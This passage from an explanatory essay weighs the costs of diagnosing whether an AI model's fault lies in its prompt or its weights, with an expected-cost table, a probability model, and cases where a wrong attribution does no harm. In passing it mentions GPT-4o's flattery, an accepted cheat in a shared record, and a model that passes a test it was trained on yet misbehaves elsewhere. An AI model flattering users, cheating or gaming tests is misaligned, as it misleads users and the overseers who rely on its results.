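| Retrain only | 150 | 50 | 120 |
| Do both | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Test, then apply the right fix | 3 | 52 | 17.7 |

Testing first is by far the cheapest option here. Even at 30 percent, it would be worth paying up to 15.3 for the test.

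To see how far this depends on the 30 percent, let p be the chance that the fault is in the weights. The expected costs are then:

edit only = 1 + 100p

retrain only = 150 − 100p

do both = 51

test first = 3 + 49p

Testing costs less than editing alone when p is above 2/51, or about 4 percent, and less than doing both when p is below 48/49, or about 98 percent. Between those limits, it also costs less than retraining alone. Testing is therefore the cheapest option unless the developer is already almost certain of the origin.

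Real tests make mistakes, which narrows the advantage. If this test is wrong 10 percent of the time, whatever the behavior's origin, always following its result gives an expected loss of 29.7, barely better than editing the prompt. Also editing the prompt whenever the test points to the weights adds only 1 each time and lowers the expected loss to 23.

Sometimes the developer can skip the separate test, edit the prompt, and retrain only if the fault remains. This would cost 16 on average if someone noticed the remaining fault at once. It is riskier if the edit might only hide the fault, because the developer could stop too early and still pay the 100.

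### When a wrong attribution does no harm

A mistake about a behavior's origin does no harm if the correct answer would have led to the same action. Rolling back GPT-4o, for example, would have worked whichever change to the model had caused the flattery. Similarly, a company that tests DeepSeek's code before using it is protected from the bugs it finds, whether or not anyone intended them.

A wrong guess is also fairly harmless when it takes little effort to act on and is easy to discover. A developer who blames a line in the prompt, deletes it and sees the fault again ten minutes later has lost very little. But the test has to be able to reveal the fault, so it should include the original circumstances, such as a shared record with an accepted cheat in it. It should also include situations that the repair did not target, since a model trained on the test can pass it and still misbehave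 elsewhere.

A repair can work even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong or incomplete. For example, adding examples of true claims fixed Tülu 3's false denials about inventions despite such a diagnosis. The original cause can still matter if the developer reuses the old data for its next model, so the error is harmless only if the developer adds the correction to that data or drops the data.

A mistaken attribution is harmless only if nobody uses it to make a decision about someone else. A user who wrongly believes that Kimi K3 is a copy of Claude may choose a different chatbot and lose nothing. If the Treasury made the same mistake, it could impose sanctions on a company for training on ordinary web pages.
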